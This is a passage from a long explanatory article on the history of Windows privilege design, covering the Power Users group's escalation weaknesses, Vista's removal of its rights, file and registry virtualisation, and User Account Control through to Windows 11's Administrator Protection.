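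| Windows Vista | None beyond those open to ordinary users | None beyond those open to ordinary users |

Russinovich judged the older Windows 2000 SP4 slightly more secure than XP SP2. The Power Users group kept the same name and much the same description across versions, so administrators had no obvious reason to expect that an upgrade would let the group's members rewrite the kernel.

Anyone who relied on Microsoft's Windows 2000 white paper to judge the Power Users group on Windows XP would have been wrong about the kernel, the most important file on the machine. The white paper stated that Power Users could only read the system files installed in the first stage of setup. Russinovich found that this was true of the kernel on Windows 2000 SP4 but not on XP SP2. He did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the Windows folders passed on generous permissions to new files,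 so a system file added later could end up less protected than the original.

Chen's article cites Russinovich as saying that Power Users could modify the kernel, but it doesn't mention that this did not apply to Windows 2000 SP4.

### Whether members could install drivers

Drivers run with the operating system's full privileges, so anyone who can install arbitrary drivers controls the machine. Microsoft's publications contradict each other on whether Power Users could install them.

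According to the white paper, only administrators had the user right to load and unload device drivers, and Power Users had only read access to the drivers that came with Windows, except for printer drivers. But article 825069 states that members could install drivers for hardware devices. Steve Riley of Microsoft also wrote, in *Plan now to eliminate "power users" from your domains*, that the group could install software and drivers, and that this was enough to become an administrator.

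Chen suggests how both could be true. On his account, a member would alter one of the installation files that tell Windows which driver a device needs, then connect the device, and Windows would install the driver. In that case, only administrators had the nominal right to load drivers, but Power Users had the effective authority to install one.

However, Russinovich's results cast doubt on this route. He found that members could change some installation files on Windows XP SP2, but concluded that they could not use those files to gain administrator rights. He had checked the permissions on a particular system, whereas Chen, Riley and the Knowledge Base article give no test results. The safest reading is that the group could install printer drivers but was never given the right to load hardware drivers, and that the hardware route may not have worked on a standard installation. This makes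 little difference to whether the group was bounded, because a member who took over a service running under Local System could then install any driver.

### Faults that Microsoft could repair

Many of the weaknesses were errors in individual access control lists. Microsoft could correct these without changing the group's purpose, because members did not need to edit the kernel or change the settings of DcomLaunch to install a program such as a word processor.

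Microsoft corrected a group of such errors in March 2006, two months before Russinovich's survey. *Permissive Windows Services DACLs Could Allow Elevation of Privilege* (2006) describes six services in Windows XP SP1 whose permissions were too loose. Four were open only to accounts that already had some special privileges, but anyone who could log on could change the other two and take complete control of the computer. The update gave the services the same permissions as in XP SP2 and did not replace any system files.

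A fix like this could take a long time to reach users. Govindavajhala and Appel found that the two worst vulnerabilities had existed since 2002 and that Microsoft had fixed them in August 2004. The researchers still found both on a professionally managed network in September 2005, because nobody had installed the update.

The same researchers found similar errors in groups and accounts that Microsoft had created for narrower jobs. Windows had a Network Configuration Operators group for managing network settings, a Server Operators group for routine server administration, and a Local Service account for parts of Windows that did not need full access. All three could change the settings of services that ran under Local System. The researchers pointed out that this defeated the purpose of the less powerful groups and accounts. Microsoft fixed several of these errors too. But it had already acknowledged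 in its white paper that Server Operators on domain controllers, the servers that manage a company's accounts, could replace Windows system files and therefore "must be completely trusted".

### The fault it could not repair

Power Users were supposed to be able to install programs for everyone on the machine, so they could choose code that other people, including administrators, would run. This is the condition for escalation that Russinovich started from. Microsoft acknowledged it in its 2000 white paper, where it listed the permissions that let members install software and run badly written older programs, and stated that the same permissions let them plant Trojan horses, harmful programs disguised as useful ones.

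Power Users could also change nearly any program that someone had added to Program Files. If another company's product included a service that ran under Local System, they could usually take over that service. VMware and the Windows Defender team had both put their services in the normal place and accepted the default permissions, so neither had made an unusual mistake. Russinovich pointed out that Microsoft could not prevent such weaknesses while Power Users could install applications.

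Microsoft could have let members change only the programs they had installed themselves, which would have protected VMware's service. But members could still have installed a harmful program for everyone and waited for an administrator to open it, and they could no longer have updated or repaired software that someone else had installed. The white paper described a safer option, in which users install programs only for themselves, in a private folder, and called it "the only secure way to allow untrusted users to install applications". Ordinary users could already do this if the program's installer supported it, so it did not require a middle group.

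Chen, too, called the problem an inherent design flaw. He argued that anyone allowed to install software, share folders and change file associations could effectively do anything else. The evidence supports him on software installation, but his claim is a little too broad, since sharing a folder does not by itself make someone an administrator.

### Other companies' software

Russinovich joined Microsoft when it bought his company in July 2006, and he returned to the subject in June 2007. Microsoft's *The Case of the Insecure Security Software* describes what he found when he extended AccessChk to cover more kinds of object, including the shared memory that programs use to exchange data. This time he looked for objects that ordinary users could change, not just those that Power Users could.

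The worst results on Russinovich's own machine came from a product from a leading security company, which he did not name. Any ordinary user, or malicious software running under an ordinary account, could switch off the product's protection, corrupt its settings, or gain the powers of Local System by replacing its programs. The product's shared memory was also open to everyone, and Russinovich thought that malicious data placed there might trigger a bug in its main service.

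He then checked his other computers and trial versions of popular consumer products, including security programs, games and internet providers' software. Some of the most popular products in each category had similar problems. He did not publish a count, so the article does not show how common the problems were overall.

*Automatic Configuration Vulnerability Analysis* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2007) counted the files, services and registry entries that could allow privilege escalation in each product. The table gives some of its results.

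| Product | Maker | Objects that could allow escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Lotus Notes | IBM | 354 files |
| Illustrator | Adobe | 170 files |
| PC-cillin antivirus | Trend Micro | 103 files and 6 services |
| VPN Client | Cisco | 18 files |
| Symantec antivirus | Symantec | 6 files |
| Windows XP | Microsoft | 7 services and 40 registry entries |

For Lotus Notes, for instance, any untrusted user on the machine could change all 354 files. Many of these files would be useful to an attacker only if a more powerful user later ran them, so a product with more of them was not necessarily more dangerous. Still, on one computer the researchers studied, installing a trusted antivirus program had made the machine less secure. Microsoft had corrected all of its own errors before the researchers reported them.

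Russinovich could only guess why so many companies had made these mistakes. New files and services normally received permissions that kept ordinary users from changing them, so developers must have loosened the permissions deliberately. He suspected that much of the software dated from versions of Windows without access controls, or assumed that its only user was an administrator. When it failed under an ordinary account, the developers chose the easiest fix and gave everyone access. A reader who commented on the article gave the common example of a program that stores its data in its installation folder. The developer loosens the folder's permissions instead of moving the data.

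These findings complicate the case against Power Users because ordinary accounts were not reliably limited either. Moving someone from Power Users to Users did not help if the machine had a product like the one Russinovich described. But an ordinary user could take over a service only if its maker had overridden the safe default, and Russinovich urged people to report such cases to the maker as bugs. With Power Users, the default itself was unsafe, so a maker that followed it still exposed its service to every member of the group and had no bug to fix.

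### Accidents and ordinary malware

Bragg argued in 2004 that for every malicious user who would try to become an administrator, many more would never knowingly do so. She wrote that companies would have to keep using the Power Users group until programs stopped requiring elevated rights. In the meantime, she recommended training users, protecting them from outside attacks and auditing how they used their special access.

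The argument is reasonable about employees' own intentions. But malicious software runs with the rights of whoever opens it, so an attacker could also benefit from an honest employee's Power Users membership. The question then is how much the group's restrictions hindered ordinary malware, most of which was not written with Power Users in mind.

The technology magazine eWeek tested this in late 2005. Its staff set up identical virtual machines that differed only in whether the user belonged to Administrators, Power Users or Users. On each, they visited a series of disreputable websites and tried to install various kinds of adware and spyware. They then restarted the machine and scanned it with an anti-spyware program. These are the results for Windows 2000:

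| Account type | Threats found | Processes in memory | Files | Registry keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | 19 | 3 | 503 | 2,500 |
| Power User | 19 | 3 | 503 | 2,278 |
| User | 1 | 0 | 1 | Not reported |

The one file found on the ordinary user's machine was in the browser's temporary storage, and none of the malware had installed completely. On the Power User's machine, only one threat failed to install, although the scanner still counted 19, perhaps because it detected the files left behind. Results on Windows XP SP2 were similar, but the browser's pop-up blocker stopped one of the threats.

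The malware mostly needed to write to shared folders and the machine-wide registry, as did the older programs for which Microsoft had created the group. Power Users could do both, so the malware did not need to make anyone an administrator. Jesper Johansson, a security strategist at Microsoft, cited the test in Microsoft's *Malware and administrative rights* as confirmation that people who run as administrators get far more malware. He added that he considered a Power User's privileges functionally equivalent to an administrator's.

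This was a single magazine test with one scanner and an unspecified selection of websites. It counted what had been installed but didn't measure how much harm it could do. A program that tried to read other users' private files, for example, might have been stopped under Power Users but not under Administrators. Even so, the results for Power Users were so close to those for Administrators, and so far from those for Users, that the test is strong evidence against using the group as protection from the common malware of the time.

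The Power Users group is easier to defend as protection against accidents than against deliberate misuse, though nobody in this debate measured how many accidents it prevented. A Power User could not casually reset a colleague's password, change the machine's password policy or delete another person's private documents. For a company whose only other choice was to make everyone an administrator, these restrictions had some value and few drawbacks.

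The Power Users group became harmful when companies mistook it for a security measure. Miller, who worked on a privilege-management product, recalled customers who said they were secure because all their Windows XP users were Power Users and not administrators. A company that believed this had less reason to do the difficult work of getting its programs to run under ordinary accounts.

Some companies built their own middle tiers instead. According to eWeek, the audio manufacturer Bose made certain employees local administrators, but Group Policy, a set of centrally managed rules, was meant to limit them to installing applications. This arrangement had much the same weakness as Power Users, because, as Miller warned in 2008, users who run as administrators can get around any Group Policy without much work.

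## Why and how Windows Vista retired the group

Windows Vista kept the Power Users group but removed the rights that had set its members apart from ordinary users. Microsoft could do this because Vista gave ordinary users safer ways to do much of what had required membership in the group. The main exception was installing software for everyone on the machine, which now required administrator rights.

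### What remained of the group

Accounts of the change differ. Russinovich, who examined a test version of Vista in May 2006, wrote that Microsoft was "neutering" the group so that it behaved exactly like Users. Steve Riley of Microsoft wrote that the company had "deprecated" it, which usually means that a feature still exists but people should stop using it. Johansson, in *New ACLs Improve Security in Windows Vista*, wrote that the group was still present but abolished "for all practical purposes". Miller wrote in 2008 that Vista had eliminated the group, so only machines upgraded from an earlier version would have one.

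Only Miller's account conflicts with the others. Microsoft's *Default local groups*, which covers Vista and several later versions, lists Power Users among the groups Windows creates during installation. By default, the group's members have no more rights than a standard user, Microsoft's term for a user without administrative rights. Microsoft's support article *Permissions and rights have been removed from the Power Users group* (2010) confirms this for Vista and later versions.

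Microsoft's main step, as Riley described it, was to remove the group's entries from access control lists wherever it found them. Much of the group's power had come from those entries, so members lost that power even though they remained in the group.

Deleting the group would have disrupted more customers. Johansson explained that many organisations had granted their own permissions to Power Users and relied on their staff being members. He expected Microsoft to remove the group completely in a later version of Windows, but it has not done so. Microsoft's *Security identifiers* still lists Power Users as a built-in group with no members by default.

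That entry also introduces a list of things Power Users can do. EventSentry's *Error Code S-1-5-32-547*, a reference page with the same wording, lists creating accounts, installing programs, managing printers and sharing folders. These were the group's powers before Vista. An administrator who read only this description could wrongly conclude that Windows still has a working middle tier.

| Date | Event | Status of the group |
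|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Microsoft releases Windows XP | Hidden from the interface, which made it harder to add members, but with its rights intact, according to Chen |
| By 2004 | Microsoft advises customers not to use the group | Rights intact |
| May 2006 | Russinovich examines a test version of Vista | Same access as Users |
| June 2007 | Johansson predicts complete removal | Present, with most of its permissions gone |
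| June 2010 | Microsoft's support article confirms the change | Present, without elevated permissions |
| Current documentation | *Security identifiers* lists the group | Present, with no members by default |

### Why Microsoft removed the rights

The simplest reason, given by Riley, was that members could install software and drivers, and anyone who can do that can become an administrator. The 2010 support article likewise stated that the old permissions had let members take full control of Windows, and that Microsoft removed them to promote more secure deployments. According to Chen, the Windows team had been trying to get rid of the group for years because of this flaw.

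Russinovich was more concerned with how companies used the group. He wrote that Microsoft wanted to force IT staff either to make people ordinary users or to make them administrators and acknowledge that those people controlled their machines. He warned IT staff not to fool themselves into treating Power Users as a secure compromise. He had not yet joined Microsoft, so he was describing its motives as an outsider, and neither Riley nor the support article mentions this motive.

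Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista* adds that the group helped some older programs run but did not address the underlying problem, which was that programs required unnecessary rights. According to Microsoft's *Why User Account Control?*, many programs even checked that the user was an administrator before starting, although they did not need that level of access.

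Johansson's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* described the feature's primary purpose as getting more people to work as standard users, which would force developers to write programs for them. Johansson did not apply this argument to Power Users, but it fits. As long as a company could get a faulty program working by moving its staff into the group, the program's maker had less reason to fix it.

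Retiring the group alone would not have put much pressure on developers, because most users were administrators, who already had more rights than the group gave. In February 2006, eWeek cited Microsoft research showing that 80% of enterprise users ran as administrators. Johansson put the share among all Windows users at over 90%. Vista therefore also made administrators run most of their programs with standard rights. As Russinovich noted, developers then had to assume that every Windows user was a standard user.

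### How Vista divided up the group's work

People had needed Power Users membership for several unrelated tasks, such as running older programs and adding printers. An employee who needed to do only one of these received the rights for all of them.

During Vista's development, Microsoft audited every operation that required administrative rights. Russinovich reports that it found many that standard users could perform without endangering the system. Vista let these users set up VPN connections, change power settings and join encrypted wireless networks. Microsoft noted in 2006 that standard users on earlier versions had to call the helpdesk for the last two.

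For other tasks, Vista let standard users go ahead only under certain conditions, or left the task to administrators.

| Task that Power Users could perform | Who could perform it in Vista |
|---|---|
| Change the time zone or power settings | Any standard user |
| Change the system clock | Administrators |
| Install a printer | Standard users, if an administrator had approved the driver |
| Install ActiveX controls, add-ons for Internet Explorer | Standard users, from sites that an administrator had approved |
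| Run older programs that write to shared locations | Standard users, with most of these writes redirected to a private copy |
| Update installed programs | Standard users, if the update had the right digital signature |
| Install new programs for everyone | Administrators |
| Create accounts and share folders | Administrators |

### The time zone and the clock

The time zone is the clearest case of Microsoft dividing one right into a safe part and a dangerous part. Windows works out the time it displays from two values:

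displayed time = system time + time zone offset

Suppose an employee flies from London to New York in January. On arrival, the laptop's system time is 15:00, which is correct for London, but the local time in New York is 10:00. If the employee selects New York's time zone, the offset changes from zero to minus five hours, so the screen shows 10:00 while the system time remains 15:00.

The employee could also get 10:00 on the screen by turning the clock back five hours, but the system time would then be wrong. According to Microsoft's *Change the system time*, Windows would put false times on new files and event log entries, and the employee might be unable to sign in to the company's network. Kerberos, the protocol that checks identities there, requires the computer's clock to agree with the network's within a limit that an administrator sets. Most company computers correct their clocks automatically,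 but the danger is much greater if an attacker can also stop the correction or direct it to an inaccurate time server.

In Windows XP, anyone who received the right to change the time zone could also set the clock to a false time. Vista added a separate right for the time zone and gave it to the Users group, so ordinary users could change the zone when they travelled. Microsoft's *Change the time zone* describes little vulnerability in this, because the system time stays the same, and recommends no countermeasures. Power Users lost the right to change the clock, which on workstations now belongs by default to administrators and the Local Service account. The process that keeps the clock synchronised also needs this right.

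This worked because the two changes affect different values, and security checks depend only on the system time. Installing software for everyone is harder to divide, because placing a program where other people will run it is both useful and dangerous. Microsoft instead had to restrict which software and drivers standard users could install.

### Approved drivers

Vista let standard users decide when to install drivers, but administrators chose the drivers and therefore what code would run with the operating system's powers. Russinovich describes policies that allowed standard users to install printer and other device drivers approved by their IT department. Miller adds that anyone sitting at a Vista machine could install a local printer if its driver was already in the driver store, the collection of driver packages that Windows keeps on the computer.

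Microsoft later had to tighten the rules for a related feature, Point and Print, which lets a computer fetch a printer's driver from a print server when someone connects to the printer. After Microsoft investigated several vulnerabilities known collectively as PrintNightmare, its *Point and Print Default Behavior Change* (2021) concluded that the feature's default settings did not protect customers well enough. Since the updates of 10 August 2021, installing or updating drivers this way has required administrator rights by default. Microsoft acknowledged that this could affect people who had previously added printers themselves, but considered the security risk serious enough to justify the change.

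Many companies already had policies restricting Point and Print. Microsoft's *Manage new Point and Print default driver installation behavior* states that the new setting overrides those policies and that no combination of other measures is equivalent to it. Administrators can still approve drivers in advance by including them in the copy of Windows they install on company computers, but by default standard users can no longer install new ones from a print server.

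### The signed installer

Riley presented a signed installer as the replacement for Power Users' ability to install software. According to him, when a standard user selects a package, a service called Trusted Installer checks that the package's digital signature traces back to an authority the computer trusts, then installs the package using the service's own higher rights. A digital signature identifies a file's publisher and shows whether the file has changed since the publisher signed it.

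Other descriptions suggest that Riley treated two different components as one. According to Johansson, Trusted Installer is the service displayed in Windows as Windows Modules Installer. It owns most of the operating system's files, so that programs running as an administrator or Local System cannot automatically replace them. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC) Patching* describes the signature check as part of Windows Installer, which installs applications. An application's original package can identify signed patches that standard users may apply later. If a patch's signature does not match the certificate, Vista asks for an administrator's authorisation.

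Riley's account also makes the replacement sound broader than it was. According to Microsoft's *Deploying and Patching UAC*, an administrator had to "publish" an application first, either on one computer or across a company's network. Microsoft's guide to User Account Control lists installing and removing applications as administrator tasks, and Russinovich states that the vast majority of installations needed administrative rights. Standard users gained a way to install and update software that an administrator had already accepted, but a valid signature did not let them install whatever they liked.

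Keeping an administrator involved made sense because a signature shows who published a program but doesn't show whether its files have safe permissions. The products in which Russinovich, Govindavajhala and Appel found weak permissions came from established companies, whose signatures would not have corrected the permissions.

### Private copies for older programs

Many older programs failed under standard accounts because they tried to save data in shared locations. Vista dealt with this by redirecting the writes, a technique Microsoft called virtualisation. For files, Russinovich describes it as follows:

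1. An older program running with standard rights tries to save a file in a shared location, such as the Windows folder or Program Files.
2. The location's access control list does not allow the change.
3. Windows saves the file in a private folder in the user's profile, and the program continues as if the original write had succeeded.
4. When the program later reads the file, Windows looks for the private copy first and uses the shared file only if there is no private one.

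The Power Users group had solved the same problem by letting members change the shared files. A member's changes could affect everyone who used the program, including an administrator, whereas a redirected write affects only the user who made it. Redirection doesn't apply to programs running with administrative rights, so it doesn't lead them to read a standard user's private copies.

Windows also redirected changes made to most of the registry's machine-wide settings for programs. The exceptions were several sensitive areas, including Windows' own settings and those that control file associations and shared components. Power Users had been able to change settings in these areas, and Russinovich and Chen had both described ways of using them to gain administrator rights.

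Redirection also excluded executable files and scripts, because otherwise each user might end up with a private version of a program that an administrator's updater could not detect. As a result, a program that tried to update itself under a standard account would fail. For some other faults, Microsoft supplied small compatibility fixes called shims. One shim made a program's check for administrator membership succeed for users who were not administrators, which helped programs that checked for membership they did not need.

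Vista redirected writes only for 32-bit programs without a manifest (an embedded description) marking them as written for Vista. A newer program that wrote to the wrong place failed, so its developer had to correct the mistake.

Redirection gave each user a separate copy of any redirected file, so if an office program kept a customer list in its installation folder, two colleagues sharing a computer could end up with different lists. These copies also stayed on that computer when a user moved to another one, even if the company's network carried over the rest of the user's profile.

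Microsoft expected redirection to let the overwhelming majority of older programs run. Microsoft's *Registry Virtualization* describes it as an "interim" technology that the company intends to remove as more programs become compatible. In Windows 2000, Microsoft had also treated Power Users as a stopgap for older software. Unlike Power Users membership, however, redirection could stay in use for years without giving a company's staff the power to change programs that administrators ran.

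### Other security changes in Vista

Many of Vista's security improvements did not replace anything the Power Users group had done. Heaton's *Applying the Principle of Least Privilege to Windows Vista* describes changes to user accounts, web browsing, services and drivers. The replacements for Power Users were mostly among the changes to user accounts.

The changes to services limited the damage an attacker could do after taking one over. Microsoft moved eight services that ran as Local System in Windows XP to Local Service, and four to Network Service, another account with fewer powers. It also restricted some services that still needed Local System. For example, Vista prevented the Remote Procedure Call service, which handles requests between programs, from replacing system files or changing the registry. Microsoft also moved many drivers out of the kernel and gave Internet Explorer a mode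 that limited which files and settings it could change.

None of this helped a standard user install a printer or run an old program. It also would not have made Power Users safe, because members could still have installed software for every user of the computer.

Most of the Power Users group's replacements let people remain standard users. User Account Control's best-known feature, the prompt that asks for approval before a program receives administrative rights, instead gave people easier access to those rights, so it was not a direct substitute for the group.

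### The cost to organisations that used the group

Microsoft initially offered companies a way to restore the permissions that Power Users had in Windows XP. In its guide to User Account Control, it told them to apply a security template, which is a file of permission settings. *Default local groups* contains similar advice.

The template did not work. According to the 2010 support article, Microsoft had started to develop it before adding Windows Resource Protection, which guards system files and settings against changes and made the template nonfunctional. Microsoft had meant to remove the template from Vista but left it in by mistake. In the article, more than three years after Vista's release, Microsoft told customers not to use it. A company that had planned its upgrade around the earlier advice would have needed another solution.

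Companies that had opened their own files to Power Users may also have had problems. Russinovich explains that Vista still treated the group as an administrative one. When a member logged on, Vista created a token for everyday programs in which group membership could be used to deny access but not to grant it. If a company had opened a folder only to Power Users, a program that a member started normally could not have used that permission. This is hard to reconcile with Johansson's explanation that Microsoft kept the group for such companies.

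Installing software required the largest change in working habits. Microsoft acknowledged in its guide that many companies had no central system for distributing programs. Others had one but still let staff install specialised software, such as a custom spreadsheet application for the marketing department. These companies now had to distribute the software themselves, send someone with administrative rights to install it, or make the employee an administrator.

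Some programs still would not run under a standard account. Miller recommended getting an updated version or, failing that, running the program in a virtual machine where the user was an administrator. Companies could also loosen permissions on particular files and registry settings, but he warned them to be very careful because those permissions were much of what separated a user from an administrator.

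For general use, Vista offered only standard and administrator accounts. Windows still had groups for narrower jobs, such as Network Configuration Operators, but no functioning group for people who needed a bit more freedom than a standard account gave them. An employee who had joined Power Users only to change the time zone could become a standard user and still change it.

The decision was harder for someone who regularly installed new software. A determined Power User could already obtain most of what an administrator account offered, so making this person an administrator granted little extra power, but it removed restrictions that had helped prevent accidents. As a standard user, they kept those restrictions but needed someone else to approve or carry out most installations.

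## Temporary administrator rights after Power Users

After Microsoft removed the Power Users group's extra rights, people still had to install software, open firewall ports and correct the clock. Windows Vista handled these tasks through elevation, which gives one program administrative rights for as long as it runs. Power Users had held their extra rights the whole time they were logged in, as had every program they started. Under User Account Control (UAC), programs start with standard rights and a person approves each exception.

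Elevation gives a program an administrator's full powers even if the program needs to change only one setting, so it doesn't create a middle tier. It limits which programs have those powers and for how long, whereas Power Users was an attempt to limit the powers themselves.

### Two identities for one administrator

Vista introduced Admin Approval Mode, which gives an administrator two identities under the same account at logon, one with standard rights and one with administrative rights. Microsoft could instead have told administrators to keep a second account for daily work, but Russinovich argues that most would have found switching so inconvenient that they stayed in the administrator account all day.

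Each identity has its own token. Windows removes all user rights from the weaker token except the five that standard users have by default, which include shutting down the computer and changing the time zone. The Administrators group stays in this token, but Windows can use it only to deny access.

Removing the Administrators group entirely from the weaker identity would have let it open some files that the stronger one could not. For example, a user might belong to both Administrators and an Accounting group, and a file's access control list might deny access to Administrators but allow it to Accounting.

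Standard users have no administrator rights of their own, so to elevate a program they need the name and password of an administrator, who usually comes over and types them in. Russinovich calls this over-the-shoulder elevation. An administrator in Admin Approval Mode only has to click Continue, which Russinovich calls consent elevation.

### From request to approved launch

Suppose an administrator downloads a drawing program and opens its installer. By Russinovich's account, Vista handles the launch as follows:

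1. Windows works out whether the installer needs administrative rights. Programs written for Vista declare this in their manifest. For older ones, Windows consults a database of known programs and looks for signs of an installer, such as the word "setup" in the file name.
2. If the installer needs those rights, a Windows service starts a small program called Consent.
3. Consent takes a picture of the screen, dims it and shows it as the background of a separate desktop that only Local System can use. The dialog appears there, so malware in the user's account cannot alter it.
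4. The dialog identifies the installer. A blue stripe marks Windows' own components, a grey stripe marks programs with another publisher's digital signature, and an orange stripe marks unsigned programs.
5. If the user cancels, the program that requested the launch receives an "access denied" error. If the user clicks Continue, the service starts the installer with the administrator's token.

A manifest can specify one of three levels. Notepad's manifest specifies the rights it inherits, so it never causes a prompt. The registry editor's manifest specifies the highest rights available to the user, so an administrator sees a prompt and a standard user does not. The third level is for programs that cannot work without administrative rights, and it always causes a prompt.

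Once the installer is running, it shares the desktop with programs that have only standard rights. Windows normally separates different users' programs by comparing accounts, but the installer and the standard programs run under the same account. Vista therefore added a second check based on four integrity levels: low, medium, high and system. Standard programs run at medium and elevated ones at high.

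By default, a program cannot change anything at a higher level than its own, even if the access control list allows it. It also cannot read the memory of a higher-level program, which might contain passwords. Windows blocks most messages from lower-level programs to higher-level windows, so malware with standard rights cannot press the installer's buttons or record what the user types into it.

### Why Microsoft did not call elevation a security boundary

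Despite these barriers, Russinovich wrote in June 2007 that elevations were "conveniences and not security boundaries".

One reason was the shared profile, the set of folders and registry settings in which Windows keeps a person's preferences. Many programs read settings and load add-ons from the profile when they start, and malware with standard rights can change both. The attack works only when the user approves an elevation, but the prompt could be a genuine one for a program the user wants to run. In the graph of accounts described earlier, the weaker and stronger identities would be separate nodes, with an arrow from the weaker to the stronger because the weaker can change what the stronger runs.

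Another weakness was that the prompt shows which program will receive administrative rights, but not what the program will do with them. An expandable section adds only the command line. After launch, the program may load code libraries, open data files and exchange data with other programs. Russinovich warned that malware could conceivably compromise it through any of these.

In over-the-shoulder elevation, the elevated program runs under a different account, so it avoids the shared profile. But it still runs in the same logon session as the user's other programs, and programs in a session share objects such as areas of memory. Malware designed around what an elevated program reads from these objects could place harmful data there in advance. Russinovich considered this attack relatively sophisticated, but because it was possible, over-the-shoulder elevation could not be called a boundary.

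Users also had no way by default to check that a dialog was genuine, so malware could use a fake password dialog to capture an administrator's credentials. A fake consent dialog did not create this risk, because clicking Continue in it elevated nothing. Russinovich therefore strongly discouraged companies from using over-the-shoulder elevation. He advised security-conscious home users to make Windows require Ctrl+Alt+Delete before they entered a password, because malware cannot intercept or simulate that key combination.

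Accounts differ on whether Microsoft once intended UAC to be a security boundary. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, says Microsoft "downgraded" UAC to a security feature once its design proved too weak for a hard boundary. Johansson maintains that Microsoft never intended to isolate programs on the same desktop from each other, and so did not treat a lack of isolation as a vulnerability. But he also criticises the company's *Windows Vista Security Guide* for presenting UAC as the primary technology for defending against malware. A customer who had read only that guide could reasonably have expected a boundary.

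### Johansson's ranking of ways to elevate

Johansson ranked five ways of working, from least to most protective:

| Rating | How the user gets administrative rights |
|---|---|
| Worse | UAC is off, so an administrator's programs always have them |
| Bad | Windows elevates administrators' programs automatically |
| Good | An administrator approves each elevation in Admin Approval Mode |
| Better | A standard user elevates programs to a separate administrator account |
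| Best | A standard user switches to a separate administrator account and does not use UAC to elevate |

The top three differ mainly in how much the stronger identity shares with the weaker one. In Admin Approval Mode, the two share the same account, profile and desktop. A separate administrator account has its own profile, so malware that ran earlier cannot easily have tampered with the settings an elevated program reads, but malware running at the same time may still be able to control that program. Switching users puts the administrative work in a different session, and Russinovich recommended it to anyone who wanted the guarantees of a security boundary.

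Russinovich and Johansson disagree slightly about the "better" option. Russinovich worried about fake password dialogs, while Johansson gives more weight to the separate profile in his ranking. A company whose support staff often type administrator passwords on other people's computers has more reason to share Russinovich's concern.

Johansson still considered the middle option far better than working as an administrator on Windows XP, where running malicious code once was enough to lose control of the machine. On Vista, the user also had to elevate something in the same session for that to happen.

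### UAC as pressure on software makers

Johansson thought the main purpose of UAC was to change how people worked and how developers wrote software, and that critics had missed this if they judged UAC by its dialogs, the part people noticed and complained about.

Johansson expected users to see fewer prompts as developers adapted their programs, which would make users more likely to stop and consider each prompt and less likely to switch UAC off. He denied that Microsoft had set out to annoy anybody, but the prompts did give developers' customers a reason to complain.

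This argument doesn't depend on elevation being a security boundary. Even if malware can get around the prompt, developers have a reason to fix a program that fails under standard rights or interrupts people every time it starts. Johansson made the same point when he wrote that the lack of a boundary did not reduce UAC's value for its main goal.

Some software makers still asked for more rights than their programs needed. Microsoft's own programming tool, Visual Studio 2005 with its first service pack, displayed a message at startup telling users to run it as an administrator. According to Johansson, only developers performing certain tasks had to do so.

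### How people responded to the prompts

Many people advised others to turn UAC off. Johansson blamed much of this advice on first impressions, because setting up a new computer involves installing a lot of software and approving many prompts. He expected far fewer prompts in the following weeks. Some buyers would not see this difference because retailers were selling computers with UAC already disabled.

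Other users left UAC on and clicked through its prompts. Johansson said people had learned to dismiss such dialogs because there were too many of them, their messages were useless, and the manuals for many devices told customers to click "yes" to the security warning. He predicted that attackers who could find no other way past UAC would ask the user to approve their program.

People habitually dismiss dialogs, so there is less reason to hope that they will come to treat prompts as decisions. Someone who does not know why administrator rights are dangerous has little reason to refuse them to a program they have just opened.

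The same habit is less of a problem for Johansson's argument about software makers. With UAC on, most of an administrator's programs still ran with standard rights, so developers still had to make their software work with those rights.

Johansson defended asking users, arguing that no software can discern the intent of other software. A security program cannot tell whether a website collects a credit card number to ship a book or to pass the number to criminals. He thought only the user could judge this, and only with proper information. The elevation dialog showed a file name and perhaps a publisher, but users needed to know what the program was about to do.

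Even a user who answered every prompt correctly remained exposed to some attacks. As Johansson pointed out, malware needs only standard rights to steal the user's own documents, so it can do this without triggering a prompt.

### Silent elevation in Windows 7

Microsoft reduced the number of prompts in Windows 7 by letting selected Microsoft programs gain administrator rights without a prompt when an administrator used them to change system settings. Users could set UAC to prompt every time, but Google Project Zero notes that few people change the default.

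The change relied on the assumption that a Microsoft program would do only what its user wanted. But the behaviour of any elevated program, including Microsoft's, can depend on things that malware with standard rights can influence. In some cases, malware could misuse one of the approved programs to gain administrative rights without a prompt. This was harder in Vista because most routes to those rights displayed a prompt.

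Johansson ranked automatic elevation for administrators second from the bottom. Windows 7 made a limited version of it the default, for Microsoft's programs only. This made UAC less irritating, but it also allowed some switches between the two identities without the user's approval.

Microsoft did not prioritize closing these paths because UAC was not a boundary. According to Project Zero, one public collection lists 81 ways to bypass UAC. The count covers many years and Windows versions, so it does not mean that all 81 work on any one computer. Major Windows updates have stopped some of them, though Microsoft never officially acknowledges such fixes, and others still work on Windows 11. Malware regularly uses known bypasses.

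### Administrator Protection and its hidden account

Administrator Protection, a newer feature of Windows 11, uses a separate account for elevated rights. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) explains that Windows creates and manages a second, hidden account for each administrator. The administrator works with standard rights. When the administrator approves an elevation, Windows creates an administrator token from the hidden account, gives it to the program, and destroys the token when the program ends.

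The table compares this with the two older methods.

| | Admin Approval Mode | Over-the-shoulder elevation | Administrator Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account that runs the elevated program | The user's own | Another administrator's | A hidden account linked to the user's |
| Profile shared with the user's other programs | Yes | No | No |
| What the user does | Clicks to approve | Enters an administrator's name and password | Approves, preferably with Windows Hello |
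| Silent elevation of some Microsoft programs | Yes, by default since Windows 7 | No | No |

Windows Hello lets users sign in with their face, a fingerprint or a PIN. The hidden account has no password that the user could know or a fake dialog could capture, which removes the main practical problem with over-the-shoulder elevation. Google Project Zero considers the feature a third form of UAC because it uses much of the same code.

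Separating the profiles blocks attacks that reach an elevated program through the user's profile. Malware with standard rights can still change the user's settings and add-ons, but an elevated program now reads the hidden account's settings and add-ons instead.

It also causes some inconvenience. If someone runs a program with administrative rights and saves a file in Documents, the file goes by default into the hidden account's Documents folder. If a user switches Notepad to its dark theme, it will still show the old theme when run with administrative rights. Microsoft warned that users might also see more prompts because it removed silent elevation.

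Programs that rely on a single profile can fail outright. Microsoft said it did not support running Visual Studio elevated with the feature on, although many tasks still worked. It advised developers to request administrative rights only for the operations that needed them, and to remove the need if possible. Johansson had hoped 18 years earlier that UAC would achieve something similar.

A separate account gives users no more information about what a program will do. A harmful installer still receives full administrative rights if someone approves it. A fingerprint check may make people pause longer than clicking a button would, but it confirms only who is approving the program, not whether the program is safe.

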